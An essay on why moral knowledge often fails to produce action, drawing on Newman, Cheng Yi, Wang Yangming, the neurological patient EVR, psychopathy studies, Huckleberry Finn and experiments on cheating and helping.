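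Newman's own example, in the section *Real Assents*, is a boy who learns lines of Homer or Horace by heart. The boy thinks them fine and imitates them in his own verses, but they seem no better than a hundred other passages that any clever writer could produce. Many years later, when he has had some experience of life, they "pierce him, as if he had never before known them". He need not have learned any more Greek or Latin in between. In *The Apprehension of Propositions*, Newman says a student can translate a battle scene correctly in an examination without imagining what happened. The best candidates may even be too busy with the grammar to imagine it.

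Two of Newman's political examples involve the Duke of Wellington. The Duke wrote a letter about the state of the national defences, which people read and accepted but did not act on for years. Eleven years later someone tried to kill Louis Napoleon, and the anger of French colonels at Britain made the danger vivid to the public, who then supported a volunteer movement. A man can evidently give real assent to one truth and only notional assent to another. The Duke had an eye for military matters and had realised the danger from the start. But when William Wilberforce, the campaigner against the slave trade, asked him to use his influence against duelling, he answered only that it was "a relic of barbarism".

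The letter is also a problem for Mill. He thinks beliefs die because people inherit them and stop discussing them, but the public had only just learned of the Duke's warning when they accepted it and did nothing.

Newman doubts that learning the arguments helps. *Notional and Real Assent* describes the disciple of a philosophical school who talks fluently but merely asserts what his master said, perhaps without realizing it. The disciple may even have learned the arguments by heart, "as a careless schoolboy gets up his Euclid". Mill took it for granted that people who learn geometry understand the proofs, but this schoolboy recites both theorems and proofs without understanding them.

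Newman had been more scathing in 1841, when he attacked two politicians, Lord Brougham and Sir Robert Peel, who hoped that libraries and popular science would improve working people. He reprints part of the attack after his discussion of real assent. To most people, he says, argument only makes a point more doubtful, and "no man will be a martyr for a conclusion". He believes the heart is reached through the imagination, by events, descriptions and other people's deeds. He thinks moralists fail to practise what they preach because they think about their maxims in the abstract and never realise them in particular cases.

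This goes too far, as his own account of the slave trade shows. He says that many people acknowledged that the trade was wicked, but that their acknowledgement had no effect until campaigners produced "tracts and speeches innumerable". Tracts and speeches contain arguments. The campaigners' most famous print, which showed captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*, surely moved people who would never have read a treatise. But the campaigners also had to answer those who said that the trade was humane or that the economy depended on it. Someone who had seen the print but couldn't answer these claims might have pitied the captives and still bought sugar.

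Price questions the importance Newman gives to mental images. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton asked people to describe how they pictured their breakfast table, and some had no mental picture and thought the phrase was a metaphor. It is hard to believe that these people could never give real assent to anything. Price suggests that a detailed description in words might serve some of the same purpose as an image. He also points out that abstract questions can dominate a pure mathematician's whole life. He concludes that assent can be more or less real, and that it is never entirely free of notions.

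Newman himself denies that real assent always leads to action. According to *Real Assents*, people act from hope, fear, affection and other motives, and imagination only supplies objects that can stir these motives. A poet may vividly imagine the rewards of military glory without wanting to command an army. The man who first feels the force of Horace's lines in middle age may likewise go on living as before.

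### The farmer and the tiger

Cheng Yi (1033–1107) was a founder of what Western scholars call Neo-Confucianism. He described a farmer whom a tiger had once mauled. When someone reported that a tiger was attacking people, everyone was alarmed, but only the farmer turned pale. Even a small child knows that tigers are dangerous, but Cheng Yi said that only someone like the farmer genuinely knows it. He concluded that people who do what they know is wrong have never genuinely known that it is wrong.

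A modern retelling, 5000yan's *谈虎色变 (Turning Pale at the Mention of Tigers)*, adds more pleasant examples, such as common people who have only heard that finely minced and roasted meat is delicious. Cheng Yi also said that he had explained the classics at twenty much as he did when he was older, but that they had since acquired a different flavour, an experience similar to that of Newman's reader of Horace.

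The farmer's pallor is useful evidence because an observer can see it before the farmer decides what to do. It isn't conclusive, since the Stoic on Gellius's ship also turned pale. The farmer may also behave no differently from his neighbours, who stay out of the woods too when there is a tiger about. A difference might appear only if someone offered them all a high price for firewood.

A bigger problem with the step from tigers to wrongdoing is that a tiger hurts the person who ignores the danger, while a lie usually hurts someone else. The father who lies to his manager will probably get through the morning safely, so he learns from vivid experience that lying works. To know about lies what the farmer knows about tigers, he would have to be hurt by one himself, perhaps as a colleague who promised the report to a client because he believed the lie. Even then he might learn only to be careful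 whom he trusts. He would still have to connect what he suffered with what he does to other people, and the farmer's story has no such step.

### Wang Yangming on knowledge and action

Zhu Xi (1130–1200), who built on Cheng Yi's work and became the most influential of the Neo-Confucians, held that knowledge and action need each other, as eyes and feet do when a person walks. He thought that action was more important but that knowledge came first, because a student has to find out what is right before he can do it.

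Wang Yangming (1472–1529) studied Zhu Xi seriously in his teens and became an administrator and military official, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*. In 1508, while he was in exile for protesting against corruption, a voice seemed to call out to him in the night. The following year he began to teach what he called the unity of knowledge and action. People soon offered him counterexamples, as Lederman (2022) recounts in *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming*.

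One of Wang's students objected that many people know they should be filial, which means loving and serving their parents, and yet are not. Wang replied that those who know and do not act simply do not yet know. Nobody, he argued, says that a man knows filial piety just because he can talk about it. He compared this to pain, cold and hunger, which a person knows only by having felt them. He added that people hate a bad smell as soon as they smell it, without first deciding to.

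Wang offered his doctrine as a remedy for a practical problem. Other scholars divided learning into two stages, first perfecting one's knowledge and then applying it. Lederman reports Wang's complaint that, because these scholars were waiting for perfect knowledge, "straight to the end of their lives they do not act".

Cheng Yi's farmer learned about tigers by being injured, whereas Wang thinks a son learns filial piety by practising it. Wang's view partly avoids the difficulty about lies, because the father would need to have told the truth when it was awkward, not to have been the victim of a lie. This is close to Aristotle's claim that people become just by doing just acts.

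But Wang Yangming's reply to his student makes it hard to see what could count against his view. The seventeenth-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi complained that what Wang Yangming calls knowledge is not knowledge. If "genuine knowledge" means knowledge that comes with action, nobody can have it without acting, but only because Wang Yangming has defined it that way. Defining a conviction by the conduct it produces creates the same circularity.

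### Knowledge without inner conflict

Lederman defends Wang by describing genuine knowledge without mentioning action. He starts from *liangzhi*, a faculty similar to conscience. Wang thinks that even the most corrupt person's liangzhi knows whether each impulse is good or bad as it arises. As evidence, Wang says that a petty man who will stop at nothing still hides his faults when he meets a virtuous one. If Wang is right, wrongdoers don't lack knowledge in the ordinary sense.

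On Lederman's reading, they are conflicted about what they know. He compares them to a native Chinese speaker who always puts her tongue in the right place to pronounce "zh" but, when she thinks about it, believes she puts it somewhere else. She knows how to make the sound, but her knowledge is worse than that of someone who also correctly describes where the tongue goes.

Lederman finds an argument for this in one of Wang's late works. Suppose a daughter feels an impulse to visit her sick father, and her liangzhi knows that it is good. The argument then has three steps:

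- if she does not love the impulse wholeheartedly, she turns away from it;
- if she turns away from it, she takes it to be bad;
- if she takes it to be bad, she does not have the higher kind of knowledge that it is good.

Lederman notes that Wang doesn't defend the second step in that passage. A daughter tired after work may turn away from the impulse while still thinking it good. To rule this out, Wang has to treat her reluctance as a kind of judgement. Socrates made a similar assumption about pleasure.

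Even so, this reading makes Wang's doctrine more than a definition. It implies that someone who has no inner conflict about a good impulse will act on it, and an observer can look for signs of conflict without relying on whether the person acts. If the daughter stays home and tells her brother that she went, she probably knows that she should have gone.

In *Précis and Response to Comments from Liu, Wilson, and Angle*, Lederman (2024) asks how long genuine knowledge lasts. He argues that Wang thought a person genuinely knows filial piety if and only if they are acting filially, though Wang did not think knowing and acting were the same thing. Stephen Angle and Liu Liangjian think Wang meant a more lasting kind of knowledge, which would lead a person to act filially whenever the situation called for it.

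Lederman replies that, for Wang, people come to know filial piety only by acting filially, whereas things don't generally acquire a disposition by exercising it. A glass, for example, doesn't become fragile by breaking. But people do become musicians by playing, as in Angle's example of the jazz double bass. Lederman thinks this example doesn't establish the kind of disposition Angle needs, though he admits that one key passage in Wang is a real problem for his own reading.

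Angle's version would be more useful for predicting conduct. If genuine knowledge lasts only as long as the act, then knowing that a son has it on Monday doesn't help us predict how he will treat his parents on Tuesday.

Scholars also disagree about what a person with genuine knowledge knows. In *Conceptions of genuine knowledge in Wang Yangming* (2021), Lederman compares perceptual, practical, normative and introspective models, and prefers the introspective one. On the perceptual model, genuine knowledge can include seeing the relevant features of one's surroundings, so a neglectful son might fail to see that his father is cold. On the introspective model, the son's problem is that he half rejects an impulse he knows to be good. *Action Just Is Knowledge* (2025) proposes another view, which treats mind, body and world as a single whole and is meant to complement Lederman's. In 2026 Angle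 published "A Halfhearted Defense" of the perceptual model, according to the *wang yangming* page of the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way.

### Vivid convictions that are wrong

Newman warns that a vivid image may represent nothing real. Price's example is a child who fully believes that the bogey-man in the shoe cupboard has black eyes. Newman says that imagination naturally intensifies assent, but that vividness is no reason to assent in the first place. He illustrates this with followers of Hume, who refuse to consider evidence for miracles because they have seen nature behave regularly every day. Many readers would reply that this experience is a good reason to doubt miracles. Both sides can find their view vivid, so vividness can't settle the question.

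The farmer might be terrified of tigers in a valley that has none, and ignore a fever that kills many of his neighbours. If his attacker had instead been a man from the next village, the farmer might spend thirty years turning pale whenever someone mentioned the place, refusing to trade with anyone from there even when it cost him money, and raising his sons to do the same. His feeling, sacrifice and persistence are all marks of conviction, but his conviction would be unjust to almost everyone in that village. Newman accepts that real assents produce fanatics and demagogues as well as heroes and saints.

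Cheng Yi and Wang could say that this man has no genuine knowledge, because nobody can know what is false. But then they need something other than vivid experience to tell them which convictions are true. Wang relies on liangzhi, which supposedly recognises every bad impulse. If Wang is right, the man should feel some conflict, or at least hide his hatred from people he respects. If the man boasts of it to everyone, Wang can still insist that the man's liangzhi recognises the hatred as bad, but then no observation could prove Wang wrong.

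Mill's remedy may be more useful here than it was for dead beliefs. He thinks people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and need discussion "to show how experience is to be interpreted". If the farmer argued with someone from the next village, he might still turn pale at its name, but he might also stop teaching his sons to hate it.

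## Judgement without motive, and motive against judgement: a neurological patient and Huckleberry Finn

Cheng Yi's farmer turned pale at the mention of tigers because one had mauled him. An American accountant whom doctors call EVR lost most reactions of that kind at 35, after surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. He could still say what a sensible or decent person would do about as well as anyone, but he no longer lived that way, and his life fell apart. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn has the opposite problem. He thinks he ought to hand his friend Jim over to slave-catchers but can't bring himself to do it.

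### What EVR still knew

According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), EVR was prudent and responsible at home and at work before the operation. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* adds that he was happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community. The tumour had grown to the size of a small orange, and the surgeons had to remove the tissue it had damaged in both frontal lobes. The damage was greatest in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes near the midline.

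His speech, memory and intelligence survived. But at work he might spend a whole day reading one of the documents he was supposed to be sorting, or an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size. His employer dismissed him, as did later ones. He collected junk. He went into business with a disreputable partner against his friends' advice and lost all his savings. His wife left him, and a second marriage soon ended too. At one point he couldn't get disability payments because his test results suggested he was merely lazy or pretending.

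*Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* credits the term "acquired sociopathy" to Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described EVR in 1985. They contrasted EVR, who had learned acceptable behaviour and practised it for most of his life, with people who never learn it.

One possible explanation was that he had forgotten the rules. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested this in a study they published in 1991, using five tasks:

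- He heard about four awkward situations, such as one in which someone has broken a spouse's flower pot, and suggested ways of dealing with them. He thought of as many relevant solutions as the comparison group.
- He heard about four temptations, such as a bank teller handing over too much money, and described what might happen next. He considered the consequences more often than the comparison group did.
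- He was given ten social goals, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood, and told a story about how someone reached each of them. He did this impeccably.
- He looked at thirty cartoons and chose which of three pictures showed the likeliest outcome. His score was normal.
- He discussed moral dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers scored the reasoning rather than the answer, on a scale of five stages, and placed him between the fourth and the fifth. By the age of 36, only about 11 per cent of middle-class American men reason at the fifth stage.

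So EVR passed both tests of a conviction that can be carried out in conversation. He could explain principles and apply them to new cases. On the task about temptations, he did better than people whose lives were in order.

The tasks were easier than life in several ways, though. Only the last task required him to choose an answer. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" The situations also did not change while he thought about them, whereas a real wife would have replied.

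They also came to him almost entirely in words, so he rarely had to notice anything for himself. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) suggests that this matters. It compared how well 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers interpreted nonverbal expressions of emotion. Only the ventromedial patients did worse than the healthy volunteers. Someone with this difficulty might know how to calm an angry wife but fail to notice when his own wife is angry.

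EVR's feelings had changed as well. When the researchers showed him pictures of burning houses and of people about to drown, he said that such things had once stirred strong emotion in him but no longer did. Damasio talked to him for many hours and never saw him sad or impatient, even when he described the ruin of his own life.

Damasio came to think that the loss of feeling explained the bad decisions. Part of his evidence was a card game that *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes. Some packs pay large rewards but lose money in the long run, while others pay small rewards and come out ahead. Healthy players learn to take cards from the second kind, and they begin to sweat slightly before they choose. Patients like EVR keep choosing the losing packs. Damasio proposed that bodily reactions mark some options as bad before a person has finished thinking about them, and that without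 these reactions all the options look alike. If so, EVR's trouble extends well beyond morals, because he would find it as hard to choose an investment as to choose to be kind.

### Whether judging an act right brings a motive to do it

Philosophers became interested in EVR because of an older argument about moral judgement. Motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having at least some motive to do it. The motive may be weak, and other motives may outweigh it. The father who lies to his manager is therefore consistent with internalism, provided he felt some reluctance. Externalists think that judgement and motive usually occur together, but only because most people also happen to have a desire that connects them, such as a desire to behave well or to spare others pain.

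Lillehammer points out in *Smith on moral fetishism* that the dispute affects what kind of thing a moral judgement could be. An externalist has to regard it as a belief, while an internalist may regard it as a belief or as something more like a desire. Some internalists have argued that moral judgements can't be beliefs, because beliefs alone never move anyone and moral judgements always do.

The philosopher Michael Smith bases his argument for internalism on what happens when people change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates his argument with Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would now expect Jones to stop protesting, unless she was depressed or weak-willed. The internalist's simple explanation is that her new judgement changed her motives.

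An externalist has to find some desire in Jones that turns each new judgement into a new motive. Smith thinks only one desire could do this, the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If Jones then helped a friend, her basic aim would be to do the right thing, and she would care about the friend's welfare only because promoting it was right. Smith calls this a fetish. He says good people care directly about their friends, and about justice and equality.

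Externalists have several answers. David Copp says that a person can want to do right and also care about her friend for the friend's sake. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that wanting to do right can lead her to care in this way. For example, someone who gives up meat because an argument convinced her it was wrong may find a year later that she cares about the pigs themselves.

Smith's argument also covers only good, strong-willed people. Both sides expect those people to act on their judgements and disagree only about everyone else.

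Externalists therefore like to discuss the amoralist, an imaginary person who makes moral judgements as competently as anyone but is completely unmoved by them. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such a speaker uses moral words in "inverted commas", to report what other people call right or wrong. For example, a criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence might tell the judge he knows what he did was "wrong" and mean only that the court thinks so.

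Hare's description fits some reciters very well, but if the only sign of the inverted commas is that the speaker isn't moved, no unmoved speaker could ever count against internalism. The description also fits some people badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary woman who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. Eventually she feels she has done enough and loses the motive, though she still thinks she ought to go on. She isn't depressed, and it is hard to believe that "ought" changed its meaning for her when she lost the motive.

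Some internalists have adjusted their theory to allow for the patient. They say that a moral judgement can occur without a motive, as long as related judgements, such as those she made in earlier years, come with one. This seems reasonable, but it gives up much of what made internalism interesting, because we could no longer infer from a person's sincere judgement what they are inclined to do now.

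### Roskies's argument from brain damage

EVR resembles the retired aid worker, but he is a real patient, and surgery changed him. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies used patients like him to argue that internalism is either uninteresting or false.

The theory is uninteresting, she says, if its defenders protect it with a condition such as Smith's, that judgement motivates everyone who is practically rational. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the theory is true by definition. It also isn't specific to morality, since it applies equally to judging that one ought to see a dentist.

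Internalism without such a condition is the view that moral belief motivates anyone who has it, because of what the belief is about. Roskies thinks the patients refute this. They use moral words correctly, reason about morals at a normal level and give the answers other people give, yet they don't reliably act on those answers. Their skin also doesn't respond to emotionally charged pictures as other people's does, which she cites as evidence that they lack the motive and don't merely fail to act on it.

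That last step is weak, because slight sweating is a sign of arousal, and a person can want to return a lost wallet without any arousal. The patients' conduct doesn't settle the matter either, since internalists claim only that there is some motive, however feeble. Saver and Damasio's tasks measured what EVR could work out, not whether he felt any inclination to do what he recommended. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine therefore reply that the patients may be motivated after all. They also suggest that the patients may lack moral concepts or be using moral words in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

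The inverted-commas reading is less plausible for EVR than for the criminal. EVR had used moral words in the ordinary way for decades, and he had nothing to gain by pretending. If he had wanted to impress the researchers with his respect for convention, he would presumably have tried to impress his employers too.

Michael Cholbi grants that the patients understand moral concepts and are not speaking in inverted commas, but doubts that they have moral beliefs. He says that reasoning well about morality only requires seeing what follows from what. Someone can see that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong.

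Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that a person who had only such conditional beliefs could not say whether it is wrong to sell human beings. To answer yes, as the patients do, a person needs the premise that enslaving people is wrong. Cholbi might say that the patients only suppose this, but he would then have to explain why damage to one part of the brain would turn all of a patient's moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

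Cholbi also argues that the patients are poor judges of what other people believe, and so may be wrong about their own beliefs. Roskies replies that the evidence concerns emotions. In the studies Cholbi relies on, the patients had trouble recognising when a remark would hurt someone's feelings, but they passed the standard tests of understanding that others can have false beliefs.

She proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. She compares it to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. A man who loses his hippocampus can still remember his wedding, and nobody doubts that he believes he was married. On her account, EVR kept his moral beliefs but lost the pathway that normally connects them with emotion and action. This would also explain why people who suffer the same damage in early childhood fail to learn moral concepts,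 which fits Aristotle's insistence on early training.

But the patients' moral judgements are not entirely normal. Science News' *Feeling Right from Wrong* reports on an experiment with dilemmas in which one can save several people by doing something terrible, such as smothering one's own crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the group. Patients with prefrontal damage chose the greater good in half of their responses, and the two comparison groups in only a quarter. There were just six patients, so the exact proportions don't mean much. The finding weakens Roskies's claim that the patients judge as others do, but not her main argument, since an unusual moral judgement is still a moral judgement, and one that many philosophers would accept in theory.

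Philip Gerrans and Kennett raise an objection that fits EVR's history better. They argue that moral judgement requires agency, the ability to run one's life over time, and that these patients have lost too much of it. One can accept that they have lost this ability without accepting that moral judgement requires it. EVR's failures to sort documents, keep to a schedule and look after his savings were not moral failures, and he treated himself as badly as he treated anyone else. So he may have had ordinary moral motives but been unable to turn them into decisions, just as he evidently wanted to make money but went bankrupt.

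If that is right, EVR's case shows that a man can know what to do and not do it, but he is a poor example of someone who doesn't care. Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, is also a poor example, because nobody tested his moral knowledge at the time. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* nevertheless lists him among the patients who challenge strong internalism.

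### Psychopathy and the rules of the classroom

People with psychopathy seem closer to the imaginary amoralist. Schneider and Koenigs list its characteristics as shallow emotion, a callous lack of empathy, impulsivity and irresponsibility. Psychologists have an old saying that psychopaths know the words of morality but not the music. Unlike EVR, many can pursue what they want quite effectively, at least for a while.

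In the 1990s the British psychologist James Blair tested how well psychopaths understand moral rules. He used a distinction that most children can draw by about age four. Children say that talking in class is wrong because the teacher forbids it, and would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second moral.

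In 1995 Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in secure hospitals. He expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventional, and so to say that hitting would be acceptable if it were permitted. Instead they treated conventional rules as moral, and said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they condemned everything because they wanted to look reformed. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

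Many philosophers took the result to show that psychopaths don't understand moral rules. This suits internalists, who can then say that psychopaths make no real moral judgements and so are not counterexamples to their view. But the result comes from only ten men, who may have been trying to impress their doctors, so it is weak evidence for this interpretation.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and asked them to pick out those that would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. To remove the incentive to condemn everything, they told the prisoners that half the acts fit this description. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although two components of the score, one emotional and one to do with antisocial behaviour, were related to doing worse.

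A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, with more than 4,000 participants. People with more psychopathic traits judged somewhat differently, but the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that psychopathy accounts for no more than 4 per cent of the differences between people's moral judgements. Trying to identify psychopaths from their answers would therefore work little better than guessing.

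This removes one of the internalists' defences, because it now looks as if psychopaths can usually tell right from wrong when someone asks them. But Hare's defence is stronger here than it was for EVR. A man who has never cared about morality could learn what other people call wrong, much as an atheist learns what counts as a sin, and he would pass Aharoni's test without having to think the acts wrong himself. Since psychopathy is a matter of degree, most people who score high on it may also care about morality a little, which is all that internalism requires.

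### Huck and Jim

Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, published in 1884, takes place in the slave states along the Mississippi before the American Civil War. Huck, a boy of about thirteen, has run away from his violent father. Jim has run away from his owner, Miss Watson, because she was thinking of selling him. They travel down the river on a raft, looking for the town of Cairo, from which Jim can reach the free states.

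As they get near, Jim talks about his plans. He will save up to buy his wife, and then they will both work to buy their children. If the children's owner won't sell, they will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck is appalled, because the children belong to a man who has never done him any harm, and Miss Watson tried to teach him manners and reading. He decides to report Jim and sets off in the canoe, feeling better. Jim, who thinks Huck is going to find out where they are, calls after him that he is the best friend Jim has ever had.

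Two men with guns then stop Huck. They are looking for five other runaways, and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them and can't get the words out. He says the man is white and lets them believe the man has smallpox, so they keep away. Afterwards Huck is ashamed for not doing right. But he reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and he resolves not to bother about right and wrong any more.

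He does bother, though. Later in the book a swindler sells Jim, and Huck writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers how Jim used to stand Huck's watch on top of his own so that Huck could go on sleeping. He tears up the letter and says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell".

Huck seems to mean his judgement sincerely, though a defender of Hare might suspect that it is in inverted commas too, since he learned it from a slave-owning town. He expects to go to hell for helping Jim, and most people would not expect that for going against a view they were only reporting. When Tom Sawyer, a respectable boy, later offers to help free Jim, Huck is shocked and thinks less of him.

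Huck is not an exception to internalism either. His judgement moves him enough to get him into the canoe and make him write the letter. Another motive outweighs it, so modern philosophers would call him akratic, though Aristotle's strict sense of the word excludes him. Aristotle mentions a similar case, Neoptolemus, a young soldier in a play by Sophocles. Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to trick a sick man, but he can't go through with it because lying pains him. Aristotle thinks Neoptolemus deserves praise for this.

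### Sympathy against a bad morality

In a 1974 article, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads the scene on the river as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow-feeling, including reluctance to hurt another person. Bennett stresses that this is a feeling and not a judgement. All the arguments Huck can think of favour turning Jim in, and he has no principle to set against them. It does not occur to him that slavery might be wrong.

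Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who organised the murder of the European Jews. In October 1943 Himmler told a meeting of SS generals that most of them knew what it was like to see a thousand corpses lying side by side, and that enduring this while remaining decent had made them hard. Bennett takes this to mean that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims, or at least thought that a decent man would, and that he saw it as a weakness to overcome. Himmler had a bad morality, as Huck did, but unlike Huck he acted on it.

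Himmler's speech is a serious problem for anyone who admires people for acting on their principles despite hardship to themselves. Enduring such hardship is one sign of conviction, and Himmler offers it as proof of his men's virtue.

Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. For example, a mother should let a doctor treat her sick child even if the child screams at the sight of him. Principles can also take the place of sympathy when people are too tired or angry to feel it. Bennett thinks Huck was wrong to give up on morality altogether, because he could have changed his moral principles instead. He advises people to let their sympathies influence their principles, and to revise a principle that keeps requiring what they can hardly bear to do. This is good advice, but Himmler could have followed it only if he had been willing to treat his feelings as evidence.

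### Whether Huck acts for good reasons

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks Bennett gives Huck too little credit. She thinks Huck doesn't betray Jim because he has come to see Jim as a person, although Huck has never put this into words and would deny what follows from it. During weeks on the raft, he has heard about Jim's hopes and fears and has seen that Jim misses his family much as anyone would. If Huck were merely soft-hearted, he would have done the right thing by luck, and would deserve no more praise than a man who spares a fly because he is squeamish.

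Like Hills, Arpaly thinks an act's moral worth depends on doing it for the right reasons, but she thinks a person can act for those reasons without recognising them as such. Huck does the right thing for the right reason while believing he is doing wrong. Hills also requires understanding, and Huck could not pass any of her six tests for it.

Twain gives some support to both readings. Shortly before he and Jim look for Cairo, Huck plays a trick on Jim, who has been grieving because he thought Huck had drowned. Jim tells him what he thinks of people who make fools of their friends. Huck takes fifteen minutes to bring himself to apologise to a slave, but he does it and never regrets it. He seems to have learned something about Jim, and general soft-heartedness probably would not explain that.

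But Huck feels sorry for nearly everybody. Early in the journey he sends a ferryman to rescue a gang of murderers from a sinking steamboat, because he can imagine how they must feel. When a mob tars and feathers the two swindlers, one of whom sold Jim, he pities them too. He may have helped Jim out of the same pity, and not because he saw that Jim in particular had a right to be free. Arpaly could reply that the murderers are also people, and that Huck is right to see this.

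Even if Arpaly is right about Huck's reasons, it doesn't follow that Huck holds a conviction, which would also affect how he treats other people in Jim's position. Huck gives no thought to the five runaways whom the men with guns are actually hunting. Near the end of the book he invents a steamboat accident for Tom's Aunt Sally. When she asks if anyone was hurt, he says no, then adds that it killed a black man. This isn't conclusive, because he is playing a part and telling her what she expects to hear. But nothing he says or does elsewhere suggests that he has extended what he knows about Jim to other slaves. His failing differs from that of Karen Jones's Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but can't recognise it. Huck recognises Jim's claim on him but has no principle to connect it with anyone else's.

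Himmler described real people of this sort in the same speech. He complained that party members all said the extermination of the Jews was in the programme and quite right, and then each turned up with his one decent Jew who ought to be spared. He was exaggerating and was hardly a neutral witness. Still, if there were such people, they show what is missing in Huck. Their sympathy for a neighbour was real and sometimes saved him, but it didn't change their opinion of other Jews.

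Motive can evidently work against a sincere judgement. People knew this without reading Huckleberry Finn, and internalists never denied it. It would be much more surprising to find a sincere judgement that brings no motive at all, and EVR's case does not quite establish that this happens. He described what a person might do when a bank teller handed over too much money. To learn whether his answer motivated him at all, someone would have had to hand him too much money and see what he did.

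## Seminarians, ethics professors and ethics students

In the 1920s the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat when the children thought nobody would find out. They also tested what the children knew about right and wrong, to see whether those who gave the best answers behaved best. Later researchers made similar comparisons with trainee ministers, ethics professors and students taking philosophy classes. Most concluded that you can't predict much about what people will do from what they say about morality or have just been thinking about. But some of the best-known evidence for this is weak, and one kind of class did change what students bought to eat.

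### Schoolchildren and cheating

*Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) describes thirteen written tests. In one, children marked statements such as "good marks are chiefly a matter of luck" as true or false. In another, they said whether helping a slow classmate with his lessons was their duty, not their duty, or only sometimes their duty. Hartshorne and May did not assume the scores would match behaviour. They thought a man's actions might be a better guide than his words to what he knows about right and wrong.

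Their reports, published between 1928 and 1930, cover about 11,000 children, mostly aged 8 to 16. In one cheating test, the researchers collected the children's answers to a school exercise, secretly copied them, and handed back the originals with an answer key for the children to grade their own work. In another, the children had to shut their eyes and put marks inside small circles. Nobody can do this well without peeping, so a very good result showed that the child had peeped.

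Moral knowledge predicted honesty only weakly, and intelligence may partly explain the connection. Brighter children cheated less, and Hartshorne and May regarded a high score on a test of ethical judgement as a sign of high intelligence.

Deciding the right answers to the knowledge tests was also a problem. Hartshorne and May gave some of the tests to sixty graduate students in education and usually took the majority's answer as correct, but they overruled the majority on about twenty questions about duties. For example, 64 per cent of the graduate students thought a child has a duty to pray at least once a day, but a child who agreed got no marks. A devout and honest child could therefore score badly, and this kind of scoring would make moral knowledge look less useful than it is.

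The variation in the children's honesty from one test to the next was a bigger obstacle. Two different tests of honesty correlated at only about 0.23 on average, on a scale from –1 to 1. Knowing that a child had peeped therefore did little to predict whether he would alter his answers, and his knowledge of right and wrong could hardly have predicted it much better. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of separate habits that people learn in particular situations.

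Several tests together measure honesty more reliably than one. If nine tests correlate with each other at 0.23, then by standard statistical theory their total should correlate with the total of nine similar tests at (9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23), or about 0.73. Roger Burton reanalysed the original results in 1963 and found signs of a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest. So a father's one lie to his manager is poor evidence about his honesty, but a record of his behaviour on twenty occasions might be quite good evidence.

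### The man in the doorway

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) tested whether people who are thinking about a moral principle are more likely to act on it. They used the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which robbers leave a traveller half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite (a temple assistant) pass him by. A Samaritan, whom they would have regarded as a religious outcast, stops and looks after him.

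In December 1970, 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk, 19 on the parable of the Good Samaritan and 21 on the jobs that suit people with their training. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk, telling some that they were already late, some that people were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the researchers but did not know which instructions a student had received. He rated each student from 0, for failing to notice that he might need help, to 5, for refusing to leave him.

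The published percentages and averages are enough to work out how many students were in each group:

| What the assistant said | Students who offered help | Average rating, talk on the parable | Average rating, talk on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3.8 (5 students) | 1.7 (3 students) |
| Go right over | 10 of 22 (45%) | 2.0 (10 students) | 1.7 (12 students) |
| Already late | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1.0 (4 students) | 0.5 (6 students) |

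Being in a hurry made a statistically significant difference to whether students helped, but the topic of their talk did not. On several occasions, a student on his way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. People often retell the experiment as proof that thinking about the parable makes no difference, and Darley and Batson wrote that such thinking "did not increase helping behavior".

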